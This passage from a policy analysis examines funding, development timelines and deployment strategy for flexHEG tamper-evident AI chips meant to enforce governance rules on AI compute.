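The project appears to have missed that target. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article from early 2026, reports that an early flexHEG prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, but that no flexHEG projects were active at the time of writing. It attributes this to the high cost of hardware security and the lack of revenue from it. The article also describes two companies still working on protective hardware, so "no active projects" presumably refers to the complete system.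 In April 2026, Ansari graded flexHEG certificates at 2 to 3 on the readiness scale, which means plausible but without a working prototype. That grade is far below 7, though it seems slightly harsh given the demonstration.

The main public funding came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors. Its 2024 call asked for prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay extra for speed. It also invited proposals to stress-test the designs or challenge their assumptions. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, of which $2.7 million came from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and the rest from Blake Borgeson:

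| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 |

The fund warned that some of these grants might not go through. It describes them all as general support, so the list doesn't show how much, if any, went to people trying to break the designs. TamperSec is developing physical protection that fits existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Both would be good candidates for funded attempts to break them.

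The grant terms could keep the most important evidence private. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required recipients to publish their work by default but allowed exceptions for tamper-evident components, whose designs might be less effective once public. A sensible compromise would be to keep the design confidential but publish the attackers' budget and results.

Other support is harder to trace. Longterm Wiki, a website that catalogues grants, lists another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for prototype work at the company Saturn Data. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 series from Petrie and colleagues, which contains designs and cost estimates but no test results.

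The grants total about $4.6 million, which is less than half of Petrie and Aarne's low estimate of $10 million for a working system and less than half the cost of one attack at RAND's Level 4. The lack of results therefore reflects the small size of the effort more than whether secure chips are possible.

### How long development would take

The published estimates cover different amounts of work, so their dates are not directly comparable. The last column assumes that a fully funded effort starts in January 2027:

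| Source | What would be ready | Time needed | Ready by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Retrofitted system, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | 2029–2031 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Built-in hardware that has displaced older chips at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| CNAS, plus four years for deployment | Hardened chips in wide use | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
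| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 6–12 years | 2033–2039 |

The CNAS row starts from an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* uses the same study's longer estimate of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. It then subtracts a year for progress since 2024, which is generous because it also describes that progress as stalled.

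None of these estimates clearly allows for an attack serious enough to force the designers to start over. If a year of testing revealed a flaw in the silicon, a new design could take another one to four years. Even a retrofit that started now would probably miss Petrie and Aarne's 2027 target by at least two years.

### The limited window

The main reason to hurry is that governments may lose their influence over the few companies that make advanced chips. Ansari notes that TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, and that Samsung and Intel were the only other significant manufacturers in 2023. If China could make competitive accelerators in large numbers, a rule imposed on those three companies would no longer cover most of the chips that matter to a treaty. A retrofit could be ready before 2032, when governments lose this influence in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, but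 under most versions of the other timetables the work would finish too late.

Nobody knows how fast the opportunity to govern AI through chips is shrinking. Ansari reviews studies whose findings range from Chinese manufacturing being generations behind in key areas to Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Guarantees that arrive in 2036 might therefore cover a smaller share of dangerous AI development, even if every accelerator has them.

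But hurrying could also close the window sooner. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. Foreign buyers who fear an untested off-switch would have a similar reason to look for other suppliers. The window matters most for rules that chip-making countries want to impose on buyers who would refuse them. It matters less for a treaty that both sides want, since China could require the agreed hardware in its own factories.

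### Waiting for evidence or deploying early

CNAS points out that governments could require the security features now and use them only when they need to, so they don't have to choose between relying on untested chips and doing nothing. Suppose the features add 1% to the price of a million accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. A government that later needed the features but didn't have them might have to replace all the accelerators for $30 billion. If replacement is the only alternative, the features are worth installing if there is more than a 1% chance that the government will need them and that they will work. If they added 20% to the price, the chance would have to be above 20%, which is hard to justify for an untested design. The features also lose value as the accelerators age, since a chip that is no longer useful for frontier training isn't worth restricting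 for that purpose.

Commercial demand alone is unlikely to produce the evidence. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if it depends on commercial demand alone. The paper acknowledges that these figures rely largely on intuition. Commercial buyers may pay for protection against theft, but they have little reason to pay for tests of whether they could remove the chip's built-in rules.

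Signed counters and sensors that only record alarms are safer to install early than other parts, because they do little harm if they fail, and they would supply the missing data on reliability. The destructive response should stay disconnected until those data exist. Connecting it later would be slow, because technicians would probably have to visit every chip. Code fixed in the silicon should go through the hardest tests before manufacture, since no update can repair it.

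The greater danger is that a government will assume a security feature works because it is installed. Early chips may be good enough for domestic reporting and for exports that a government would have approved anyway. Before using them to stop a catastrophic training run, a government should have the results of a well-funded attempt to break them and at least a year of data on false alarms. Rival states could begin by using the chips to support inspections while their own laboratories keep trying to break the chips. If one of those laboratories succeeds, its government will still have the inspections.
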